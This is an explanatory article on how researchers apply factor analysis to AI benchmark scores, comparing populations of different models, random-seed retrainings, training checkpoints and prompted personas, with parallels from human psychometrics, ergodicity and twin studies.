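# Random seeds and training checkpoints as populations for studying how AI abilities correlate

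## Four populations of test takers

Psychologists study the structure of human abilities by giving many people the same tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g* for general intelligence, accounts for the pattern. Researchers now run the same analysis on AI systems, chiefly large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. AI models take the place of the people, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring, take the place of the mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) dates the first such study to 2023.

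Unlike a person, an AI model can be rebuilt, which matters for this method. A laboratory can train the same network ten times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and save copies of each network at every stage. All of these copies can take the tests, and so can one finished network answering under many different instructions.

### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with test takers as rows and tests as columns. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers.

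| Test taker | Arithmetic | Reading | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 60 |

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns move together from row to row. In this table, arithmetic correlates 0.8 with both reading and coding, and reading correlates 0.7 with coding. A test's average difficulty doesn't affect its correlations. Coding is by far the hardest of the three, with a mean of 40 against 65 for reading, but adding 20 points to every coding score would leave the correlations the same. The correlation matrix is a square grid that holds the correlation for every pair of tests. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold when every pair correlates above zero.

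Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Kearns gives the basic model as *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is the list of one test taker's scores, *f* is that test taker's standing on the factors, and *e* is error, meaning whatever is specific to one test or one occasion. The numbers in *L*, called loadings, measure how strongly each test reflects each factor.

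In a model with a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so the small table can be solved by hand. The square of the arithmetic loading is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.7, or 0.91, so the loading is 0.96. Reading and coding each have a loading of 0.84. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and this share averages 77% over the three tests. The factor is a general factor because all three tests load positively on it. The fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings have only three correlations to reproduce. With ten tests there are 45 correlations, and one factor can easily fail to reproduce them, in which case the analyst has to add a second.

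Many AI studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures the most variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines the "G-factor" of AI models as the first principal component. The method has no separate term for measurement error, so its percentages of explained variance are not quite comparable with those from factor analysis.

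Both methods work from the correlations, which depend on how the rows differ from one another, so neither method describes test taker C alone. The test takers in the rows are the study's population, and for AI there are four quite different ways to choose it.

### Four ways to fill the rows

Most studies use a between-model design, in which the test takers are different models. The tests stay fixed, but the models differ in nearly everything else, including company, training data, network size and release date. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks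 of different kinds (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

Such a set of models is an unusual sample. Krakauer points out that developers design each release to improve on earlier ones, so early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which alone raises correlations. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks whose test takers span many years. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own testing, and doubts whether language models form a "population" in the statistical sense.

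The rows can instead hold one network trained repeatedly. The training recipe (the architecture, the data, the training procedure and its settings, known as hyperparameters) stays the same in every row, and only the seed changes, the number that sets the random choices of a run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They did this because an experiment on one trained network supports conclusions about that network, while researchers usually want conclusions about the procedure that produced it. Networks that differ only in their seed often have nearly the same accuracy, but their internal responses can differ substantially. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights,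 and all ten scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. They then measured how far apart each network's internal responses were for every pair of 1,000 test images. In the final layer, two networks shared on average only 44% of the variance in those distances. Mehrer and colleagues treat the networks as individuals, much as a neuroscientist treats brains. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can also behave differently on unfamiliar data, a condition that researchers call underspecification.

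A third population consists of checkpoints from a single training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in training. The recipe and seed stay fixed while the amount of training varies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 154 checkpoints per run, closely spaced early in training and then saved every thousand steps up to step 143,000. Checkpoints come in a fixed order and each develops from the one before, so they are more like one child's school records than a class of children.

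In a within-model design, the weights stay fixed. Each row is the same finished model under a different prompt, under a different persona (a description of a character for the model to play), or in a repeated sample. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave each model 272 Taiwanese students' answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it predict each student's answers to six others. The correlations across these 272 personas resembled those among the real students, and were stronger in the larger models than among the students. The questionnaires measure traits, not abilities, but the table has the same form as a table of ability scores.

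When researchers treat prompted copies of a model as different people, the differences between copies may come partly from the wording of the prompt rather than the persona. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small models with five personas, combining each persona with rewordings that kept the meaning the same, such as a paraphrased instruction or a different symbol for the answer options. For a substantial share of the questionnaire items, the rewordings explained more of the variation than the personas did.

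Repeated samples from one model have the opposite problem, because there may be nothing to correlate. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) uses single questions as columns and compares two kinds of rows: different models, and repeated passes by one model over the same questions. Across 24 models, the largest pattern was overall skill, as expected. Within one model, twelve runs with independently drawn answers showed no detectable correlation between questions. The test could have missed a small cluster of linked questions, though it would usually catch a weak link spread over many. The model's chance of getting a given question right is the same on every pass, so its success on one question carries no information about the next. Correlations did appear when all the questions in a pass shared the random numbers used for picking words, or the same worked examples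 in the prompt. Factors found with this design can therefore only reflect variation that the researcher introduced.

### What a seed controls

A random number generator sets a network's initial weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. It also sets the order of the small batches of training data, and training adjusts the weights after each batch. Some training recipes add more randomness, such as randomly flipping or cropping images. The seed determines all the numbers the generator produces, so the same generator given the same seed always produces the same numbers in the same order. In the PolyPythias runs, the seed also affects how the software divides the training text, because it shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of equal length. Two seeds therefore divide the same text into different sequences.

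Most language models go through two stages of training. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained network on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style. Each stage has its own seed. Sellam and colleagues treat the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of test questions as three separate sources of chance in a score, and they fine-tuned each of their 25 networks five times per language task to separate the effects of the first two. If twenty networks with different fine-tuning seeds all start from one pretrained network, they cannot differ in anything that happened during pretraining. A third kind of seed, the sampling seed, governs how a finished model picks its words and has no effect on the weights. Ali's experiment uses this kind.

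Training runs that use the same seeds can still differ. Computers round after each addition, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of addition, and a graphics processor splits its sums among thousands of parallel lanes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that two types of hardware can also draw different "random" numbers from the same seed, because each has its own generator. A deterministic software setting makes a run repeatable on one machine but not across machines. To get results that match to the last bit on different hardware, the team had to fix the order of every sum and compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

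These tiny rounding differences have sizable effects. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02 among image classifiers trained with identical seeds, against 0.027 with different seeds. By these figures, hardware accounts for a little over half of the variance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, separated the sources of chance more carefully, training 100 small image classifiers for each source while holding the others fixed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when the only source of variation was a low-level graphics library that accepts no seed. Two networks from the same group disagreed on 10% to 11% of the test images.

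Summers and Dinneen then trained a network twice, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest step the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the two accuracies differed by more than 10 points (30.85% and 41.27%). Both reached about 90% by the end, but over many such runs this change produced nearly as much variability as all the other sources combined. Training amplifies any disturbance, so the source hardly matters. A seed is best thought of as a label for one draw from the models a recipe can produce, and a second run with the same seed on ordinary hardware is, for most purposes, another draw. The evidence comes from small networks and from test data similar to the training data, and larger models may behave differently.

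### Whether the four tables agree

Researchers can use the same benchmarks and scoring in all four tables and check whether the tables give the same factors. If the same general factor appears in all four, it would be reasonable to treat it as a property of how these networks work. A general factor that appears only across different models might reflect the AI industry more than any network.

A general factor across models does not necessarily reflect a single ability inside each model, though people often assume it does. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want them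 all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Krakauer similarly distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it.

The same confusion has a long history in the study of people. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden consider a test item that 70% of people at a given level of intelligence get right. Each of these people might have a 70% chance on every attempt, or 70% of them might always succeed and the rest always fail. Both possibilities fit the usual data, which come from one sitting per person. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a factor found by comparing people does not by itself describe a process inside any of them.

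In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults each do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days, then correlated each person's task scores across days. The general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the structure of the correlations differed from one person to the next.

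Retrained networks allow a comparison that no study of people can offer. Every network comes from the same recipe, so no developer has spent more on coding for one than for another, and the contingent explanation does not apply. If a general factor still appeared across seeds, it would need some other cause. If it vanished, that would be evidence against the deep reading, provided that the scores differed from seed to seed by more than noise.

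## Why the factor structure can depend on the population

Two AI models from different companies differ because the companies used different training recipes and because each training run had its own random seed. In a table of many models, the correlations between abilities reflect both kinds of difference, but mostly whichever is larger.

### Adding up two kinds of difference

Covariances, unlike correlations, can be added together. The covariance of two tests is the average, across test takers, of each test taker's deviation from the mean on one test multiplied by their deviation from the mean on the other. A test's covariance with itself is its variance, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation (SD). The correlation between two tests is their covariance divided by the product of their SDs.

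Suppose a laboratory writes many recipes and trains each one with many seeds. Every network's score equals its recipe's average plus the network's own departure from that average. Within each recipe the departures average out to zero, so they have no covariance with the recipe averages. The total therefore splits into two parts, a result that statisticians call the law of total covariance:

total covariance = covariance between recipe averages + average covariance among seeds within a recipe

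This holds for every pair of tests and for the variance of each test. The part that comes from differences between recipes can have a different structure from the part that comes from differences between seeds. Recipes might differ mainly in one general way, because some use far more data and computing power, while seeds might differ in several small, unrelated ways.

In an invented example, arithmetic and reading scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points across recipes and correlate at 0.9. Among seeds of the same recipe, the standard deviations are 1 point for arithmetic and 3 for reading, and the scores correlate at −0.3.

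| Source of difference | Variance, arithmetic | Variance, reading | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between recipes | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Among seeds | 1 | 9 | −0.9 | −0.30 |
| Total | 101 | 109 | 89.1 | 0.85 |

The negative correlation among seeds barely changes the total correlation. If it had been +0.3, the total would have been 0.87. A perfect negative or positive correlation among seeds would have moved the total only to 0.83 or 0.89. In a sample of 156 models, chance alone shifts a correlation of this size by about 0.02 in either direction. A bigger sample of models wouldn't reveal the correlation among seeds, because with one network per recipe the analyst sees only the total in the bottom row, and a covariance of 89.1 could be 90 − 0.9 or 88 + 1.1.

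Real seeds can matter even less than this. If recipes had an SD of 10 points, the 0.25-point spread among Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers would account for less than a thousandth of the total variance, although the spread can be much larger on unfamiliar test data.

The total correlation also depends on how much the recipes vary. If the recipes in the example had an SD of 2 points on each test and still correlated at 0.9, the total correlation would drop from 0.85 to 0.33. A study limited to closely matched models could therefore find a much weaker general factor than a study of all models, even if nothing about the networks had changed.

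To separate the covariance between recipes from the covariance among seeds of the same recipe, a researcher needs individual scores from at least two networks per recipe. If a laboratory reports only the average of five seeds per recipe, the covariance among seeds can't be estimated, but a fifth of it remains in the covariance between the averages.

### Weak correlations from an unchanged structure

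Suppose a researcher trains one recipe many times and finds that test scores hardly correlate across seeds. These weak correlations alone don't establish that the general factor found across models comes entirely from differences between recipes, though it may.

In a model with one factor, the covariance of two tests is the product of their loadings times the variance of the factor. The variance of each test is its squared loading times the variance of the factor, plus a residual variance specific to that test. If two tests each have a squared loading of 0.8 and a residual variance of 0.2, and the factor has a variance of 1, then each test has a variance of 1, and their covariance and correlation are both 0.8. The table shows what happens when the factor's variance shrinks while the loadings and residual variances stay the same.

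| Variance of the factor | Covariance | Variance of each test | Correlation | Loading after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the factor's variance is a hundredth of its value in the first row and the correlation is close to zero, even though the test scores depend on the factor in exactly the same way. An analyst who standardises the scores within each population, as is usual, would report loadings of 0.89 across models and 0.20 across seeds, and might wrongly conclude that the tests measure something different across seeds.

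Seeds could easily produce this pattern. Networks from one recipe share their data, size and amount of training, and these probably account for much of what makes one model better than another at everything. The residual need not shrink to match. Part of it is luck on particular questions, and each network has its own luck. If the residual variance also fell to a hundredth of its old value, the correlation would return to 0.8. So a weak correlation among seeds means little until the researcher knows the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between networks. (Standard methods exist for estimating reliability and correcting for noise.)

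Small samples also make weak correlations hard to detect. With 25 networks, as in the MultiBERTs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.2, so a true value of 0.04 would be undetectable. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 2,500 networks.

Some results would still be evidence that the structure had changed. When a single factor's variance shrinks, every covariance shrinks in the same proportion and none changes sign. If arithmetic and reading lost their covariance while reading and coding kept theirs, or if two tests with positive loadings correlated −0.3 across enough seeds, reduced variance in the general factor could not fully explain the result.

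### Ergodicity

Psychologists have long asked a similar question, whether correlations found by comparing people also hold within one person over time. The mistake of assuming that group results describe individuals is called the ecological fallacy. Many writers credit the idea to a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, but Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces it back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, illustrate the problem with an invented diary study in which every participant feels less anxious after a drink, yet the participants who drink more are more anxious on average.

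The psychologist Peter Molenaar gave the problem its modern form in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where he borrowed ergodicity from statistical physics. A process is ergodic if many people measured once give the same means, variances and covariances as one person measured many times. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015), Molenaar explains the idea using a cube of scores, with people along one edge, tests along another and occasions along the third. One slice through the cube contains everyone's scores on a single occasion, and another contains one person's scores on all occasions. The same cube can describe AI models if recipes replace people and seeds replace occasions.

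A normally distributed process is ergodic only if it is both stationary and homogeneous. Stationary means that its average and pattern of variation stay the same over time. Homogeneous means that every person follows the same model, which in factor analysis requires the same number of factors and the same loadings, error variances and correlations between factors. Learning and development are by definition not stationary, so Molenaar concludes that most of the processes psychologists care about are not ergodic. In those cases, he argues, there is no lawful relation between the structure across people and the structure within a person.

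Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, found two to four times as much variance within individuals as within groups, and argued that group results apply to individuals only when a process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this requirement is too strict because ergodicity is a matter of degree. Once researchers control for differences between people or for changes over time, the remaining structure may be the same at both levels. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence, and note that good experimental design can help achieve it.

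This weaker condition is the useful one for AI. Strict ergodicity fails because it would require every recipe to have the same average score, and developers write new recipes to get better scores. But researchers can subtract each recipe's average, as the law of total covariance does, and check whether the loadings among seeds match those among recipes. *Ergodic subspace analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) makes a finer comparison by sorting combinations of tests into those that vary mainly between people, mainly within them, or in both ways. Researchers could use the same method to sort variation between recipes and among seeds.

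### What a factor says about one individual

Borsboom and colleagues examine the same gap in terms of causes. They ask what it could mean to say that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. A study of many people supports only the claim that someone less intelligent than Einstein would probably have scored lower. With height, changing the individual has the same effect as replacing him with someone else. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach a high shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that the same holds for intelligence.

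In the invented example with arithmetic and reading, if a recipe is one point better than another at arithmetic, its networks should on average be 0.9 points better at reading, but a network that is one point better at arithmetic than others from the same recipe should be 0.9 points worse at reading. Two networks with equal arithmetic scores therefore have different expected reading scores if one's arithmetic score is due to its recipe and the other's is due to its seed.

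A single factor across people is also weak evidence of how many factors each person has. Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had their own factor model, with one factor for some, two for others and so on. A model with one or two factors fitted the data from all these people at one moment extremely well, although most of them had a different structure. By analogy, there could be one strong factor across 156 models even if the seeds of every recipe had a different structure.

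Borsboom and colleagues sort psychological traits by how they behave within a person. A trait is "locally homogeneous" if the same factor structure holds across people and within each of them, and "locally heterogeneous" if the structure within a person differs between individuals. It is "locally irrelevant" if it hardly changes within a person, because repeated tests then show only noise. General ability in a finished AI model seems to be locally irrelevant, which would explain why Ali detected no correlations across repeated passes by one model.

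Repeated testing is much easier with AI than with people. Borsboom and colleagues point out that to learn a person's true chance of answering a question correctly, researchers would have to ask the question many times and erase the person's memory after each attempt. They therefore regard the assumption that individuals match the group as untestable. A language model with fixed weights has no memory of earlier sessions unless the researcher supplies one, so researchers can easily ask it the same question many times.

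The philosophical dispute over whether factors act as causes within individual people remains open. Borsboom and colleagues held that a factor can cause differences between people without acting as a cause within any individual. Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a factor is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each person. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models that treat factors as causes. Researchers could test some of these assumptions in networks by retraining them, changing the recipe, the seed or the amount of training separately, and measuring what happens to every ability.

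### A hundred days of testing

The most thorough comparison in people is the daily testing by Schmiedek and colleagues, which took each participant roughly six months. The nine tasks covered perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory, with one verbal task, one numerical task and one using shapes or positions for each ability. In one speed task, for example, participants decided whether two strings of letters were identical. The researchers set the difficulty of the memory tasks for each participant so that scores had room to rise and fall.

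They calculated a correlation matrix for each person from that person's scores across days, and compared it with a matrix across people from tests taken before the daily sessions began. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical matrices and grows as one matrix becomes a worse approximation of the other. The average distance was 5.90. If every participant had shared the structure found across people, sampling error alone would have produced about 0.85, and no participant's confidence interval included that value. For comparison, a matrix in which the three abilities were completely unrelated was only 0.80 from the real matrix across people, and a matrix with a single factor in place of the three abilities was 11.36 from it.

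Practice accounts for part of the within-person structure. Participants improved on the tasks over the six months, which made their scores on different tasks rise together, much as progress in the AI industry makes newer models better at everything. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after subtracting each person's smoothed trend. The table gives the loading of each ability on the general factor.

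| Ability | Across people | Within a person | Within a person, trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

These people may have had the same structure all along, with less variation in the general factor from day to day. This is a serious possibility because daily variation is small. Schmiedek (2013) analysed nine tasks taken by 101 younger and 103 older adults in 100 daily sessions, and found that differences between days were reliable but made up only a small part of the variation. Most of what feels like a good or a bad day comes from faster fluctuations. Small daily variation would explain why the individual tasks had weaker loadings after the trend was removed. For example, the working memory tasks had loadings of 0.46 to 0.50 on their own ability factor across people,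 but 0.16 to 0.44 within a person after the trend was removed.

Less variation in the general factor can't easily explain the table, though. It should lower the loadings of both episodic memory and perceptual speed, but one rose and the other disappeared. The participants also differed from one another by more than chance would explain. The factor structure itself seems to have changed, at least for these tasks.

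Working memory scores also became less correlated with a standard measure of reasoning. After correction for measurement error, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.96 before the daily sessions and 0.50 to 0.68 afterwards. The matrix across people was further from the within-person matrices after the sessions than before, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The differences affected how well the researchers could predict a person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. Predictions based on the person's own correlations were useful. With the correlations across people, and with the trend removed, predictions for almost every task were no better than guessing the person's usual score. Similarly, strong correlations across models might not help predict whether a seed that happens to be good at reading will also be good at coding.

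### Seeds as people, twins and days

Mehrer and colleagues favour comparing networks with people, and the comparison holds in one respect. Like a person, a network has lasting abilities, which a researcher can test with as many tasks as needed. However, people also differ in genes, schooling and family, which are more like a training recipe than a seed. Networks that differ only in their seed are more like a group of people with the same genes who went to the same school and read the same books. A study of different models is a closer match for an ordinary study of people.

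Identical twins are closer to that description. *Added Value Measures in Education Show Genetic as Well as Environmental Influence* explains how researchers use twins to divide the variation in a trait into a genetic part, a part due to the environment a family shares, and a remainder that even identical twins don't share. The remainder corresponds to the differences among seeds, and both include measurement error.

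Twin research suggests that genetic and non-genetic influences on mental abilities have different correlation structures. In *Pathfinder*, Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2021) report that diverse mental tests correlate about 0.30 on average, while the genetic influences on them correlate about 0.80. If the tests are about equally heritable, the total correlation is an average of the genetic and non-genetic correlations, weighted by heritability, so the non-genetic correlation must be below 0.30. The analogous pattern in AI would be for abilities to correlate less across seeds than across training recipes.

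Networks trained with different seeds are only partly like identical twins. Twins have different friends, illnesses and teachers, whereas the networks see the same training text in a different order. Twins also start with the same DNA, while networks with different pretraining seeds start with different weights. Networks that share their pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds are more like twins. Twins also come in pairs, and two people are too few for a meaningful correlation matrix.

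Werkhoven, Bravin and colleagues (2021), in *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype*, studied hundreds of fruit flies so inbred that the whole population had only about 75 single-letter differences in its DNA. They tested each fly for 13 days on behaviors such as walking, preference for light and reaction to smells. After they combined the measures they had expected to correlate, 38 remained. Most of these were uncorrelated or only weakly correlated, and the largest component explained 13.8% of the variance.

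Werkhoven and colleagues then repeated the tests with genetically varied flies. The overall pattern looked similar, with many independent dimensions and few strong correlations, but the particular correlations hardly matched. Across all pairs of measures, the correlations in one population correlated only 0.11 with those in the other. The researchers add that the two populations differed in genetic background as well as in diversity, and that measurement error can make correlations look sparse. Such error would also lower the 0.11.

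*Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* describes how tiny chance events, such as a vibration or a change in temperature, add up during development until genetically identical animals, like these flies, behave differently even in the same environment. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, training a neural network similarly amplified the smallest possible change to a single weight.

Training one recipe with many seeds is somewhat like testing one person on many days, and each seed's score is a small departure from the recipe's average. Days have an order, however, and people carry practice over from one day to the next. Training runs don't affect one another, so there is no trend to remove and the stationarity condition holds automatically. Checkpoints from one run have an order, so they are more like days in this respect.

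Noise is also easier to reduce with seeds than with days, because a researcher can keep giving a trained network new arithmetic questions until its score is precise, but can't take more measurements of a day that has ended. The design still doesn't guarantee the homogeneity condition. Seeds of one recipe may have a different factor structure from seeds of another, and checking this requires training several recipes many times each.

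## Factor structure across different models and across prompts

Almost all the evidence on how AI abilities correlate comes from studies that compare different models. Most of them report a large general factor that accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the variance. Part of that factor reflects how big and how recent the models are, and researchers disagree about how much would remain without those effects. Far fewer studies use differently prompted copies of one model as the population, and the factor analyses among them seem to use personality questionnaires, not ability tests.

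### The first analyses of different models

Ryan Burnell and three colleagues published the first such analysis in 2023. According to Kearns, the rows were 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023, with between 410 million and 530 billion weights. The columns were tasks from HELM, a large suite of language tests, and pairs of tasks correlated 0.56 on average. The team used exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst picks the number of factors and any test may load on any of them. They kept three, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension was the largest, with 33% of the variance that the three factors jointly explained, and it correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The three factors reproduced the correlations between tasks poorly by the usual standards of psychology, as the team had expected with so few models.

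Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They removed redundant models from the 3,862 listed in March 2024, which left 591. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which tests load on which factors and then checks whether those factors can reproduce the correlations between tests. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, among others. According to Kearns, no division of the 12 tests into such factors fitted acceptably. A simpler model fitted, with a general factor that loaded on every test and a narrower factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. The general factor had an average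 loading of 0.81 and accounted for 66% of the variance.

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons why the figure is higher for language models, neither of which has to do with how the models work. First, their benchmarks were exceptionally reliable, and noise weakens correlations. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.73 is measured as 0.58, so human tests with ordinary reliability would make the same structure look weaker. Second, the 12 tests were more alike than the parts of a good intelligence test would be, and none involved spatial ability. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

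### Larger and newer samples

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models using scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The researchers chose ten well-known benchmarks for which more than 100 models had results. They set the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than factors found in random data of the same size. One factor met this criterion, and it explained 75% of the variance.

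They concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, and they built three new tests to measure something else. Scores on one of them, a set of picture puzzles in which the model completes a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with models' averages on the general benchmarks. This fits Ilić and Gignac's concern that similar tests exaggerate a general factor. But only ten models took the new tests, and with so few, a true correlation of 0.6 could produce a result of 0.09.

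Kearns analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks, all from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sport and a puzzle about who is lying, and the highest was 0.93, between two tasks about reading attributes off a list. The first factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors jointly covered, and the second explained 16%.

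*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance in WILD, another collection of benchmark results. Parallel analysis allowed up to three factors in WILD and five in Kearns's data. Sample size explains part of this disagreement. With a few dozen models, random scores can produce a large factor by chance, so a real factor must be very strong to pass the test. With thousands of models, the threshold is low enough that minor factors also pass.

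Krakauer assembled a much smaller set, with 39 major releases from 2019 to 2025, 14 benchmarks and 42% of the possible scores filled in. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare. All 28 correlations among them were positive, from 0.42 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.82. Krakauer then split the models by release date and calculated the first principal component of four benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding) within each period. The last column of the table gives the share of variance that the first component exceeds 5% of the time when the scores are scrambled, for the same number of models.

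| Release period | Models | First component | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | not calculated |

Krakauer links the decline to specialisation. In the first period every company was building larger models in much the same way, and in the last period some began to train models to reason at length before answering. The final figure, 64% from four models, is very weak evidence for this explanation. Scrambled scores from seven models exceed 64% one time in twenty, and chance produces such high figures even more often with four. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or an unchanged one, and Krakauer treats it as descriptive only.

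The fall between the first two periods is based on more models, and it was slightly larger (92% to 77%) when Krakauer added a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Krakauer argues that the fall must be real, because models from the same few months have had little time to improve on one another. However, the first period lasted 13 months and the second about six, so models in the first period had more time to improve on all the tests together. That alone could have made their general factor look stronger.

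The first component also tends to explain a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, it explains 63% of the variance with four tests but 53% with 19.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another, but most of the negative average results from the method itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders then have to add up to about zero, and five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero correlate −0.25 on average, with or without a trade-off. The pattern of the correlations is more informative.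 Competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53), which suggests that narrower groups of abilities exist alongside the general factor.

### Tests of competing factor models

A large first factor doesn't rule out other descriptions of the same correlations. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) compared six factor models using answers from more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The answers were to individual questions from six benchmarks, which cover instruction following, difficult puzzles, competition mathematics, graduate science, reasoning about stories and broad knowledge. Thousands of questions are too many for one analysis, so the team repeatedly drew small sets of questions, fitted all six factor models to each set and averaged the results.

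| Factor model | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factors | One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor that drives six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark factors, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
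| Correlated bifactor | A general factor plus six benchmark factors, free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit measures the gap between the correlations a factor model implies and the real ones, and psychologists regard 0.06 or less as excellent. Prediction is the chance that, given one correct and one incorrect answer it hasn't seen, the factor model assigns the higher probability to the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

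Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which does well on both measures. The two models with freely correlating factors reproduce the correlations well but predict new answers badly, a sign of overfitting. The separate-factors model predicts as well as the bifactor model, probably because an AI model's other answers on the same benchmark already predict its next one well. The case for a general factor therefore depends on the misfit column, where the separate-factors model does worst.

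The more flexible factor models still fitted well when the researchers shuffled the questions at random among the six benchmarks. This complicates the case, because it means the benchmark factors only partly correspond to what the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Hardy and colleagues also point out that bifactor models of human data tend to overestimate the strength of the general factor, and nobody has checked whether they do the same with language models.

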